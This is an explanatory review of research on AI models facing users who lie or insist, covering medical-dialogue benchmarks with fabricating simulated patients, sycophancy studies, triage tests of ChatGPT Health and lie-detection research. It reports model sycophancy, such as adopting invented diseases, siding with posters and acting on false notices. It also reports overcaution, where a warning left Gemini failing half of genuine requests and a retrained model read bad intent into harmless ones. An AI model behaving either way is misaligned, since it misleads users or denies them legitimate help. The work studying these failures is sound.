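| Disclosure | Reluctance | −2.8 | Withholding | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatience | −6.6 | Dominating the conversation | −8.2 |
| Expression | Vagueness | +0.7 | Incoherence | +2.4 |

There were 17 kinds of patient: a cooperative one, one for each of these ten behaviours, and one for each of six pairs of extreme behaviours. Each kind was used with all 85 cases and all five models, which made 7,225 conversations.

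Fabrication was the only behaviour that caused a statistically significant loss in every model. It lowered scores by between 18.8 points (GPT-5.4) and 30.6 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro), while withholding information lowered them by 5.9 to 14.1 points. Gemini was the best of the five models with cooperative patients, at 90.6%, but fell behind GPT-5.4 with fabricating ones, so skill at diagnosing honest patients evidently does little to prevent errors with dishonest ones.

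In the positional vertigo case described earlier, for example, the patient is a 59-year-old man whose withholding script hides 9 of his 15 facts. He plays down his vomiting out of embarrassment. He also leaves out that the dizziness was brief and came on when he moved his head, because he thinks neither matters. He reveals a hidden fact only after the doctor asks about it directly, explains why it is relevant and reassures him.

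Luo and colleagues describe the fabrication script for the same man inconsistently. In one place they say he invents slurred speech and blurred vision. But in the version in their appendix, he contradicts himself. He denies vomiting and later admits it, and he says the episode lasted 10 to 15 minutes before agreeing that it was closer to three. The difference matters because a contradiction gives the doctor a clue that an invented symptom does not.

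Other patients clearly invented symptoms. One had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs, and made up a pounding headache and a sore neck. Together with his real fever, these suggested meningitis. The average loss of 22.4 points may therefore combine the effects of invented symptoms and of stories that keep changing.

### When patients invent and withhold at once

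People who invent an illness often hide facts that would expose them, so Luo and colleagues also tested behaviours in pairs. They used an observed-to-expected ratio to check whether two behaviours together did more damage than expected from their separate effects.

For fabrication and withholding, the calculation starts with the 78.8% accuracy for cooperative patients. Fabrication alone reduced accuracy to 56.5%, which is 0.717 of the original figure. Withholding alone reduced it to 68.9%, or 0.874 of the original. If the two effects were independent, a patient who did both would leave the models with both fractions of their original accuracy:

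expected accuracy = 78.8% × 0.717 × 0.874 = 49.4%

The observed accuracy was 40.2%, which gives a ratio of 0.81 (40.2 / 49.4). A ratio of 1 would mean that the behaviours did not make each other worse. The three pairs that included fabrication had ratios between 0.70 and 0.81, while the three without it had ratios between 0.97 and 1.09.

All five models diagnosed the man with vertigo correctly when he only made false statements, and again when he only withheld facts. When he did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain that can warn of a stroke. The facts he withheld would have contradicted his false statements. Only Qwen diagnosed him correctly, after asking whether the dizziness had started when he changed the position of his head, for example by rolling over in bed.

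### Why more questions do not undo an invention

A patient who withholds a fact still knows it, so a good question can bring it out. When a patient invents a symptom, more questions may produce more true facts, but the false one remains part of the evidence unless the patient retracts it or the model rejects it.

Luo and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the patient's true facts came out in the conversation. Compared with cooperative patients, those who withheld information or dominated the conversation lowered this share by about 8 points and diagnostic accuracy by 8 to 10. Patients who fabricated lowered the share by only 6 points but lowered accuracy by 22.4.

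There is good evidence that longer questioning helps models recover withheld facts, but weaker evidence that it improves the diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek usually questioned patients for 17 or 18 turns, and Claude and Gemini for 9 to 11. When patients both withheld facts and dominated the conversation, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek lost fewer facts. But when patients withheld facts, DeepSeek's diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.7 points, even though it asked the most questions, while Qwen's fell by 5.9 points with about 12 turns.

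The vertigo script also instructs the patient to give in to a persistent, reassuring doctor, but a real patient might not. For example, the man with chest pain could deny taking Viagra no matter how kindly the triage assistant asked.

Some questions do help against fabrication. In the case that looked like meningitis, Claude asked what medicines the patient took, learned that he took the antipsychotic haloperidol, and made the right diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did not ask about his medicines. The patient had invented symptoms but had not hidden his medicines, so a routine question could still lead to the right diagnosis. Luo and colleagues conclude that fabrication generally calls for checks against examinations, laboratory results or records.

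### How much of the loss is the model's fault

A perfect reasoner would also reach wrong conclusions if someone gave it well-chosen false symptoms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that positional vertigo is nine times as common as a small stroke among men like the one in the script, and that 30% of the stroke patients have slurred speech but only 1% of the vertigo patients do. If a man falsely reports slurred speech and the model believes him, correct reasoning multiplies the odds of a stroke by 30. The odds go from nine to one against a stroke to 30 to nine in favour, a probability of 77%.

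The model's estimate could be more accurate if it allowed for lying. Suppose it factored in that 5% of patients without slurred speech would claim to have it. About 6% of vertigo patients and 34% of stroke patients would then report it, so the report would be less than six times as likely with stroke as with vertigo, and the estimated probability of stroke would fall to 38%. But an honest man who was having a stroke would also get 38%, since the model would have the same information about both men.

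Luo and colleagues did not estimate how well an ideal reasoner could have done with the same conversations or test human doctors on the scripts, so nobody knows how much of the 22-point loss was avoidable. Some of it may come from sycophancy, but some would probably remain in a model that had none. Medical schools already train students with actors who play patients. Actors could use these scripts to consult both doctors and models, which would show whether doctors do any better.

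The scoring can also count a reasonable answer as a failure. One patient with haemophilia hid his bruising, swollen joints and family history. The models diagnosed bleeding after a tooth extraction, and Luo and colleagues accept that this was the correct interpretation of what he had disclosed.

On the other hand, a score for diagnosis can miss a dangerous lie. The man with chest pain could hide that he takes sildenafil and still receive the correct diagnosis of angina.

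### Muddled patients

Honest confusion had almost no effect in MedDialBench when it affected only how patients spoke. In VeriSim, a test by Mansouri and colleagues, it reduced accuracy by 15 to 25 points, even though no patient intentionally invented symptoms. The test used 300 cases and gave each patient two of six difficulties, such as poor memory and shame.

Of the seven models, the best, Qwen-2.5-72B, fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and the worst, Mistral-7B, fell from 58.0% to 33.5%. Conversations also became 34% to 55% longer. Training on medical texts gave no clear protection, perhaps because textbooks rarely include rambling patients.

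Mansouri and colleagues found that an irrelevant remark had misled the model in 43.6% of failures. For instance, a pneumonia patient's mention of a family trip might lead it to look for travel-related infections. In 38.2%, the model had not clarified an everyday phrase such as "sugar problems", and in the rest it had settled on a diagnosis too early.

The two studies probably disagree because their patients were confused in different ways. Luo's incoherent patients talked a lot, and slightly more of their true facts came out as a result. Mansouri's patients could also forget facts or withhold them. The models also differed. Mansouri's dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at following a rambling story. Running the newer models on Mansouri's patients would help separate these explanations.

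### Tests and diseases that do not exist

A simpler experiment puts one false detail into a written case and checks whether the model accepts it. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short cases, each with an invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives examples, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin". One model described the nonexistent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

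The models treated the invented details as real in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. According to EMARKETER's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, a one-line warning that some of the information might be inaccurate reduced the average from 66% to 44%.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes this experiment as unlike real-world use because it involves intentional misrepresentation. That objection is weak, since patients do misrepresent things on purpose. A bigger problem is that they seldom do it by inventing a blood test. A model with enough medical knowledge could notice that "serum neurostatin" does not exist, but it could not use that knowledge to discover that a particular man had taken Viagra. The experiment also measured whether models repeated or elaborated on the false detail, not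 whether it changed the diagnosis.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) describes a later study that used more realistic material. Nine models received more than a million prompts, some of which were real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added. The models could repeat false claims written in familiar clinical language. This is closer to the danger in a summarising system, where a patient's false statement can end up in a professional-looking note that another model then reads.

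### Relatives who play symptoms down

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, including how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days. The *Peer Review File* for their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, describes 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In half of the versions, a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

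These remarks made a significant difference only in borderline cases, where the doctors had accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. In those cases, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of answers with such a remark (32 of 240) and 3.3% without one (8 of 240).

The danger seems modest, however. Of those 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, which is barely more than half. The share would probably have been larger if the models had simply accepted the reassurance. Only 3 of the 480 borderline answers fell below the lowest level that the doctors considered safe. A relative's opinion is also easier to discount than a false fact, because a wife who says "he's always like this" leaves the reported symptoms unchanged, while a false statement that the pain stopped an hour ago alters them.

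The study drew more attention for its result on emergencies. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%). But the 64 answers covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original instructions, which required a letter from A to D. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21% when they asked for a single letter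 for the same rewritten cases.

Much of this variation may come from the scoring. The free answers typically told patients to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The scorers counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of all the free answers, the advice depended on something the model did not know. Such advice could help even a patient who has lied, because he knows the truth and can follow the part that applies to him.

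Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran all 16 versions of two emergency cases on two newer models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus recommended it in only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the other case, which involved a dangerous complication of diabetes. Its recommendations varied most when the relative's reassuring remark was present. Such a remark may therefore sometimes matter even in an emergency, although two cases are too few to estimate how often.

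Users are unlikely to spot these errors from a model's stated confidence. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the models underestimated. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. Neither study tested false accounts, but a model that reports high confidence in its mistakes on accurate information will probably do the same on false information.

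### Whether simulated patients lie like people

The MedDialBench and VeriSim results depend on language models that play patients, and these can be poor substitutes for people. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with simulated users, those users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones. The simulated users' scores on a scenario also did not help predict how well real people would identify conditions in it.

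Some models are also bad at playing someone who misleads. When Luo and colleagues were choosing a model to play their patients, they checked whether candidates followed nine points in the script for a difficult patient. Claude Opus 4.5 followed all nine, but GPT-5.1 followed only two and otherwise acted like a slightly reserved but cooperative patient. If GPT-5.1 had played the patients, lying would have looked much less harmful in the benchmark.

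*The Average Patient* (2026) offers the closest comparison between simulated and human deception. It tested 17 models on mostly psychiatric questionnaires and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. Two real patients with equally severe depression may have different symptoms, one sleeping badly and the other feeling worthless, but the simulated patients tended to have a moderate amount of every symptom. The models also exaggerated severity. Those told that they were mildly depressed typically scored 12 on a scale where 5 to 9 counts as mild.

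For deception, the researchers used data from an earlier study of 69 injured students and 39 uninjured students who were told to imagine that claiming an injury would get them a tuition discount and that nobody would find out. All rated 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The feigning students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total score. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often.

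The models' feigned answers also differed from the students'. Students who feigned did not have higher total scores than the injured ones, but 15 of the 17 models raised their totals when told to feign, and chose "extremely" more often. People seem to understand that reporting every symptom is not believable. This comparison used only 39 feigning students and one questionnaire, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that models simulate lying more crudely than people lie. A detector that catches simulated liars could therefore do worse on people.

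Luo's patients may be more realistic than these, because each one worked from detailed case facts. In *The Average Patient*, giving models a real person's symptoms restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. But a language model also wrote the lies in MedDialBench, and nobody has checked whether real patients tell similar lies.

Most false answers documented by surveys and urine tests are omissions or denials, such as a smoker saying she does not smoke. The losses of about 10 points from withholding and denial are therefore probably a better guide for an ordinary clinic than the 22 points from fabrication. The fabrication figure is more relevant to disability or injury assessments, where some people have a reason to invent an illness and time to prepare.

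## Why models tend to believe the user, and what happens when they do not

Suppose the man with chest pain tells the triage assistant that sildenafil is safe to take with nitroglycerin. The model can check this against what it learned from drug labels and textbooks. If he says instead that he has not taken sildenafil, those sources cannot show whether that is true. The same applies to most of what users say about their own lives, though a model may notice when two of their statements conflict.

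Most experiments on whether models believe their users test claims about the world, because researchers can score the answers. The results apply only partly to claims about a user's own life. A model that agrees that London is the capital of France is being sycophantic, because it gives up a correct answer it could otherwise have given. It has no such answer to give up when a man with chest pain says "I haven't taken Viagra", and believing him is usually reasonable, since most men with chest pain haven't taken it. The pressure to agree probably still applies, though, because a model that gives up a correct answer when a user insists is unlikely to resist a claim it has no information about.

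### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

A model cannot examine a patient, but it can partly check his opinion about which illness he has by comparing it with the symptoms he describes. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, rewrote 1,391 exam questions and case reports as patients' own accounts. Nine models read each account and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted for three turns that he had a particular illness but never added a symptom, so the nine models had little reason to change their answers.

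The researchers graded the patient's belief by how far it was from the truth: the correct diagnosis, a plausible wrong one, a real disease unrelated to the case, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented illness such as "Avernex syndrome". When the patient named a wrong illness, the models moved it to the top of their list in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 32.1% when the wrong illness was plausible.

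Eight of the nine models changed their diagnosis less often as the user's belief became less plausible. But Gemma 3 27B still adopted the invented illness half the time, and four models adopted it more often than a real but unrelated disease. The two commercial models did much better, with GPT-5.6 Luna adopting the invented illness in 2.8% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. They adopted the plausible wrong diagnosis more often, in 15.7% and 10.7% of conversations respectively.

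How often models gave in also depended on how the patient argued. They gave in most often, 43.0% of the time, to a patient who said his case was rare and that doctors had dismissed him for years. For the other three characters, such as a worried reader of health websites, the average rates were between 12.6% and 21.9%.

In another 19.5% of conversations, the models abandoned their first diagnosis for one the patient had not suggested. When the patient expressed mild doubt without naming an illness, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time. They seem to have reacted more to the patient's objection than to the patient's own belief about the illness. High stated confidence did little to prevent these changes. After mild doubt, MedGemma, a version of Gemma with medical training, dropped 26.7% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped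 93.5%.

Some of these shifts may have done no harm, because models often get the harder case reports wrong anyway. But every model lost accuracy on the exam questions. When the patient held a plausible wrong belief, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 31.9 points, and by about 12 points for both commercial models. Manoranjan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes. Reasoning might have made the models firmer or, as other research suggests, helped them rationalise the patient's belief.

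These simulated patients were mistaken rather than lying, but a liar could use the same words. Someone who wants a particular diagnosis for an insurance claim may be able to get the model to agree by insisting, without inventing a symptom.

### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training, a late stage in which developers train a model towards the answers that people rate more highly. People like agreement, so the model learns to agree. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training.

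In the models tested, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Developers typically first train a model on example requests with good replies. After that stage, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Commercial models are far larger and their developers may train them differently, so the finding might not apply to them.

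Models may accept what users say about themselves because their training examples treat such statements as true. A model learns to leave out the peanuts from an example in which someone with a peanut allergy asks for a recipe. It would be odd to write an example in which the assistant asks for proof of the allergy.

Training a model to be friendly can make it more likely to agree with a false claim. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in 2025). They rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the warm models and the originals questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories.

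On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a false belief ("I think the answer is London"), and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. To test whether retraining itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals, or better.

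A hospital might reasonably want a warm triage assistant, because an embarrassed patient may tell a kind listener more. A warm assistant might hear about the Viagra more often, but it might also be less willing to press a man who denies taking it. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test statements about users' own lives, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### One side of a quarrel

Advice on personal conflicts depends almost entirely on the user's account. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models endorsed what the poster had done in 51% of them on average.

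The forum's readers also had only the poster's side, and they still found against him. The posts therefore contained enough facts to show he was at fault, so the 51% reflects the models' partiality rather than missing information. If a poster had left out the worst thing he did, the readers might have sided with him, and the test would have excluded his post. A model that matched the forum's verdict every time could still misjudge a poster who left out something important, such as money he had borrowed from his sister.

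Cheng and colleagues also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. The half whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, replies that took the user's side were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which would give the brother one less occasion to bring up the loan. People also trusted these chatbots more and often called them "objective" or "fair".

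One way to test whether a model favours the person telling a story is to give it the same story from both sides. Yang and colleagues used a test that does this with 1,591 forum posts, each retold from the other party's perspective. A model that finds both tellers blameless is siding with whoever is talking. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models revise their moral judgements, lists this bias among the behaviours that earlier tests have found.

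*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model also leaned towards the user. Telling a model to ignore what it knew about the user did not help and sometimes backfired. Showing it the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had not seen that information helped a lot. In a family quarrel, a copy that did not know which sibling was asking would also lack relevant facts, such as the loan.

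Unlike family quarrels, lawsuits give researchers a court's finding about what happened. For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts wrote two versions of each of 461 Chinese and American cases, one based on the client's beliefs and one on the court's findings. A simulated client told the client's version to each of 26 models, which asked questions and then wrote a legal memo.

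GPT-5.5 did best overall. It scored 0.84 out of 1 for collecting the facts and 0.93 for making only claims that the consultation supported, but only 0.58 for treating those facts correctly in light of the court record. A memo can evidently reflect what the client said and still be wrong about the case. Zhang and colleagues describe models turning a client's unverified story into legal analysis that favours the client.

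Reviewers had checked that each disputed belief could be discovered or inferred from the undisputed facts, so the lost score was probably avoidable even though the models never saw the other side's evidence. A court's finding may also differ from the truth, because an honest party can lose for lack of proof.

People sometimes leave out facts that would help their own case. In *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates read real cases for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6% of the key details, and the other eight included 68.1%. The study is tiny, but it makes sense that people who don't know which facts matter will leave out some helpful ones.

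A model can make such gaps worse by filling them in. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which models silently assumed values for missing facts 41.1% of the time. If the rest of the story is one-sided, the assumptions may well favor the same side.

### Doubt that does not change the action

Models often express doubt, but it may have little effect on their advice. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 replies about ambiguous social situations. In 63 of them, the model used words such as "maybe" or "possibly" but still built its reply around a single interpretation.

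*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models act on notices they doubt. The researchers wrote 196 false notices, some asking for passwords or payments and others announcing a change of schedule, location or procedure. Five models rated the credibility of each notice from 1 to 7. A simulated user then asked the model to do what the notice said, using tools that could send messages, make payments or update a calendar.

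The models often acted even on notices whose credibility they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 27% of these cases, Qwen3 14B in 99%, and the other three in 63% to 73%. Gemini refused every request for passwords or payments but acted on 48% of the false practical notices, although it had given these an average credibility rating of 1.7. Its decisions seem to have depended more on the kind of action requested than on whether the notice was true.

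Acting despite doubt can be reasonable. The user had asked for the action, and adding a doubtful appointment to a calendar does little harm if the assistant also says that the notice looks odd. Kanaan and colleagues did not separate actions that came with a warning from those that did not. When the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by almost half, but so did correct actions on genuine notices.

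Asking the models for the rating reduced harmful actions by 15 points on average. If a hospital tests its assistant by first asking it to rate how credible each patient sounds, the assistant may therefore do better in the test than in use, where nobody asks.

The false notices came from third parties, and the user was the potential victim. When users falsify the input themselves, a model would have to doubt the person it is trying to help. That is probably harder for a model trained to agree with its users, although this experiment cannot show it.

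### When models doubt too much

The simplest remedy is to warn the model about misinformation. Kanaan and colleagues tried this and also gave the models genuine notices, to see whether the warning made the models handle those worse.

| Model | False notices acted on, without → with warning | Genuine notices acted on, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
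| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

The warning made Gemini much safer, but Gemini then failed to carry out about half of the legitimate requests. The warning reduced harm almost as much in Gemma 2 27B, with a much smaller drop in legitimate requests completed. The size of this drop varies a lot between models, so a developer would have to measure it for each one.

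In another part of the study, models marked down statements that were mostly true. The researchers had generated thousands of news-like texts about recent events, intending them to mislead. Two people checked a sample of 150 and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable and 8 misleading, with none verifiably false. After a warning about misinformation, two of three models rated such texts less credible, so much of what might look like healthy scepticism was doubt about true statements.

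Models can easily go wrong on recent news. Suppose a patient says that the FDA has found hidden sildenafil in a supplement he takes. He is right if he means the May 2026 notice about Erectus Plus, but a model whose training data ended in 2025 has no record of it. The model can't check this claim from memory, just as it can't check a claim about the man's own life, but anyone with internet access can look it up. A model that assumes the claim is false because it has no record of it would dismiss the most useful thing he said.

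Training on text about people can also make a model wary. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) generated four sets of about 12,000 documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, describing how people use AI chatbots. The sets covered the same tasks and settings and differed only in the motive they gave to most users. For instance, researchers used chatbots to review the literature for the public's benefit in one set, and to mislead funders by leaving out contrary evidence in another. In the other two sets, people wanted to advance their own careers or simply finish the task.

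The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3 32B on each set and gave the copies harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of requests. The copy trained on the set about exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of the harmless requests. The original model and the other copies did so for at most 2%.

This suspicion did not make the model better at distinguishing benevolent users from exploitative ones. Given five earlier requests from the same user, the other models judged an ambiguous request more harshly if the history was exploitative than if it was benevolent. The suspicious copy attributed bad intent to 99% of ambiguous requests before seeing any history, and a benevolent history did not lower that rate.

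Suspicion did not make the model safer either. On a scale of how much help it gave, the suspicious copy scored 0.27 on malicious requests, against 0.03 for the original, and 0.79 on harmless ones, against 0.87. It also scored highest on a test of manipulative and callous traits, so it had apparently learned something about how to behave as well as what to expect. It was less sycophantic than the others, though, which is one effect a developer might want.

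Trusting everyone is also risky. In a game where the models could send money to a stranger, the copy trained on benevolent users still sent $4.30 of its $10 to someone who had exploited ten previous players.

Kumar and colleagues measured how models judge users' intentions, not whether models believe what users say. Their documents were also much more one-sided than real writing about AI users. Still, when exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed their picture of users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on ordinary web text. The researchers did not report whether the 1% share also made the model suspicious of harmless requests.

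The result is a reason to be wary of training a medical model on documents about how often patients lie, which is the obvious way to make it less gullible. Such training might raise the model's estimate of how common lying is without teaching it which patients are lying. In most clinics, honest patients would then suffer most of the harm.

Training on matched examples looks more promising. Kanaan and colleagues trained two small models on false notices paired with refusals and genuine notices paired with the correct action. They tested the models on real scam messages and false claims from fact-checking archives. Llama acted on 27% of these, down from 78%, and still carried out 97% of genuine requests. Gemma 2 9B improved even more but carried out only 84% of genuine requests. The protection was weaker when nobody asked the models to rate credibility first, and for Llama it also varied between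 training runs.

That method works only if false examples differ from true ones in some way a model can learn. Scam messages often contain odd links and urgent demands, but a statement like "I only take a blood-pressure tablet" reads the same whether or not it is true.

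## How well lies can be detected from text

Psychologists have studied the differences between true and false statements for decades, often by testing whether people can tell them apart without training or evidence. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research on 24,483 judges. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

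If half the statements were lies, those judges would have called 57% of all the statements true. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023) gives this tendency to believe people, known as truth bias, as a possible reason for the poor results. But truth bias mostly affects which mistakes people make. More suspicious judges would catch more lies but also accuse more honest people, so their overall accuracy would barely change.

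A better explanation is that liars give few clear signs of lying. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying. The two matched fairly well, which suggests that people were mostly looking for the right signs, but the signs were faint. They conclude that making liars and honest people behave more differently would help more than teaching judges what to look for.

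Faint signs might still be useful to a computer, which can combine hundreds of them and apply the same rule to every statement.

### How a detector is built

Researchers collect statements and label each one true or false. They then measure features of each statement, such as its word count, how often it uses "I", or how many details of time and place it gives.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reviews several psychological theories that suggest which features of a text to measure. Inventing a story takes effort, so liars may use simpler sentences and fewer words like "but" and "except". They may also avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie and leave out details that someone could check.

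Next, a program called a classifier learns how much weight to give each number. Here is a made-up example with only one number, the count of details about time and place:

score = 0.8 − 0.4 × details

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A statement with four such details gets a probability of 31%, and a statement with one gets 60%, so a program that flags everything above 50% flags only the second. Training adjusts the 0.8 and the 0.4 until the program classifies as many of the labelled statements correctly as it can. A real classifier may have hundreds of weights.

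Newer systems replace the hand-picked counts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model by training it further on the labelled statements. Without this training, they can still ask a model whether the writer is lying.

A fair test of any lie-detection program needs statements that were not used to develop it. The hardest and most informative test uses statements from a different source than the development data, because a program can learn quirks of one collection that have nothing to do with lying.

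### Twenty-five years of detectors

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports published up to the end of 2025, which described 6,136 models. They could pool the results of 3,653 models, tested on 97 datasets. The average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), adjusted to a test in which half the statements are lies, so guessing would score 50%.

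That is far better than unaided people do. But accuracy varied widely, and it depended more on how researchers had collected and labelled their statements than on how advanced the model was. The table shows some of the differences that Loconte and colleagues estimated, holding the other choices constant.

| Choice | Compared with | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model, usually just prompted | Conventional statistical classifier | −1.2 |
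| Smaller language model of the BERT type | Conventional statistical classifier | +3.5 |
| Test on a different dataset | Repeated tests within one dataset | −4.7 |
| Statements from an online experiment | Statements from an offline experiment | +18.5 |
| Lies assigned by instruction but not checkable | Every statement checkable | +5.7 |

Large language models did not improve lie detection in the pooled reports. But only 12 of the reports used them, mostly without training them for the task, so the result is weak evidence of what a large model could do after fine-tuning.

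Some of the drops on new data were much larger than the 4.7-point average. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which a detector trained to recognise false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about people's plans. Researchers tested only 24% of the models on an independent dataset, so many of the published figures are probably too high for a system that will judge text from people outside its training data.

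A more basic problem is that researchers often do not know which statements are lies. They could check every statement against the ground truth in only 12.46% of the reports (36 of 289), for example because the participants were describing a video the researchers had also seen. In 38%, they told some participants to lie and trusted them to do it. In another 26%, they inferred the labels from something else, such as a court's verdict or the impressions of people who read the statements. Since people recognise lies only slightly better than chance, a program trained on their impressions learns what sounds dishonest to them.

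The estimates in the table are rough too. The same method gives an accuracy of only 12.8% for models tested on the least reliable labels, which is hard to believe because reversing their answers would make them right 87.2% of the time. Loconte and colleagues warn that nearly all these labels came from a single kind of data, so their analysis could not separate the effect of the labels from that of the source.

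### Whether there is a ceiling

Loconte and colleagues argue that accuracy in detecting lies from words has a ceiling of about 70% to 75%. Their main evidence is that very different methods reach similar accuracy. Trained people who score transcripts by hand for features such as amount of detail reach about 70%. Interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%, compared with 56% in an ordinary interview. Software reaches 74.4% after 25 years of improvement.

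Weaker methods fall below that range. Programs that count single kinds of words reach 55.2%, and looking only for checkable details gives 59.7%. An earlier analysis estimated that combining many cues should give nearly 68%. Adding cues therefore helps up to a point, as expected if each carries a little information and many overlap.

The agreement between methods suggests a limit but does not establish one. An average over thousands of good and bad models can't show how well the best possible model would do. The figures for hand scoring may also be too high, since researchers often calculated them on the same small samples they had used to choose the scoring rule. If so, the match with 74.4% is partly a coincidence.

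Loconte and colleagues think current research habits are unlikely to raise the ceiling on detection accuracy, but they do not claim it is permanent. They propose pooling the existing datasets into one large multilingual collection and fine-tuning a single model on it. Such a model might learn signs of lying that hold across topics, if any exist. They also want research teams to compete on the same data and to freeze a finished model before testing it on newly collected statements.

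Detectors may be less accurate than they seem. Experiments with uncheckable lies scored 5.7 points higher than those in which researchers could check every statement, so switching to checkable statements would improve the labels but could lower measured accuracy at first.

### What the earlier successes may have measured

Velutharambath and colleagues doubt that deception leaves any reliable trace in writing. They argue that most earlier datasets contain other differences between the true and false texts, and that classifiers learn those instead.

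About a quarter of the reports in the Loconte review used a set of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones came from workers paid through Mechanical Turk. A program could score well on this set by distinguishing travellers' writing from paid workers' writing, without detecting dishonesty at all.

For their first German dataset, Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to write a persuasive text for a given claim, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. The writers then reported whether they believed the claim. If they did not, the text counted as deceptive, whether or not the claim was true.

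Writing an argument can change the writer's mind, which would make the labels wrong. So for a second German dataset and an English one, participants chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, then confirmed and explained their choice. They then wrote one argument for their belief and one for the opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. The three datasets contained 1,031, 968 and 804 texts.

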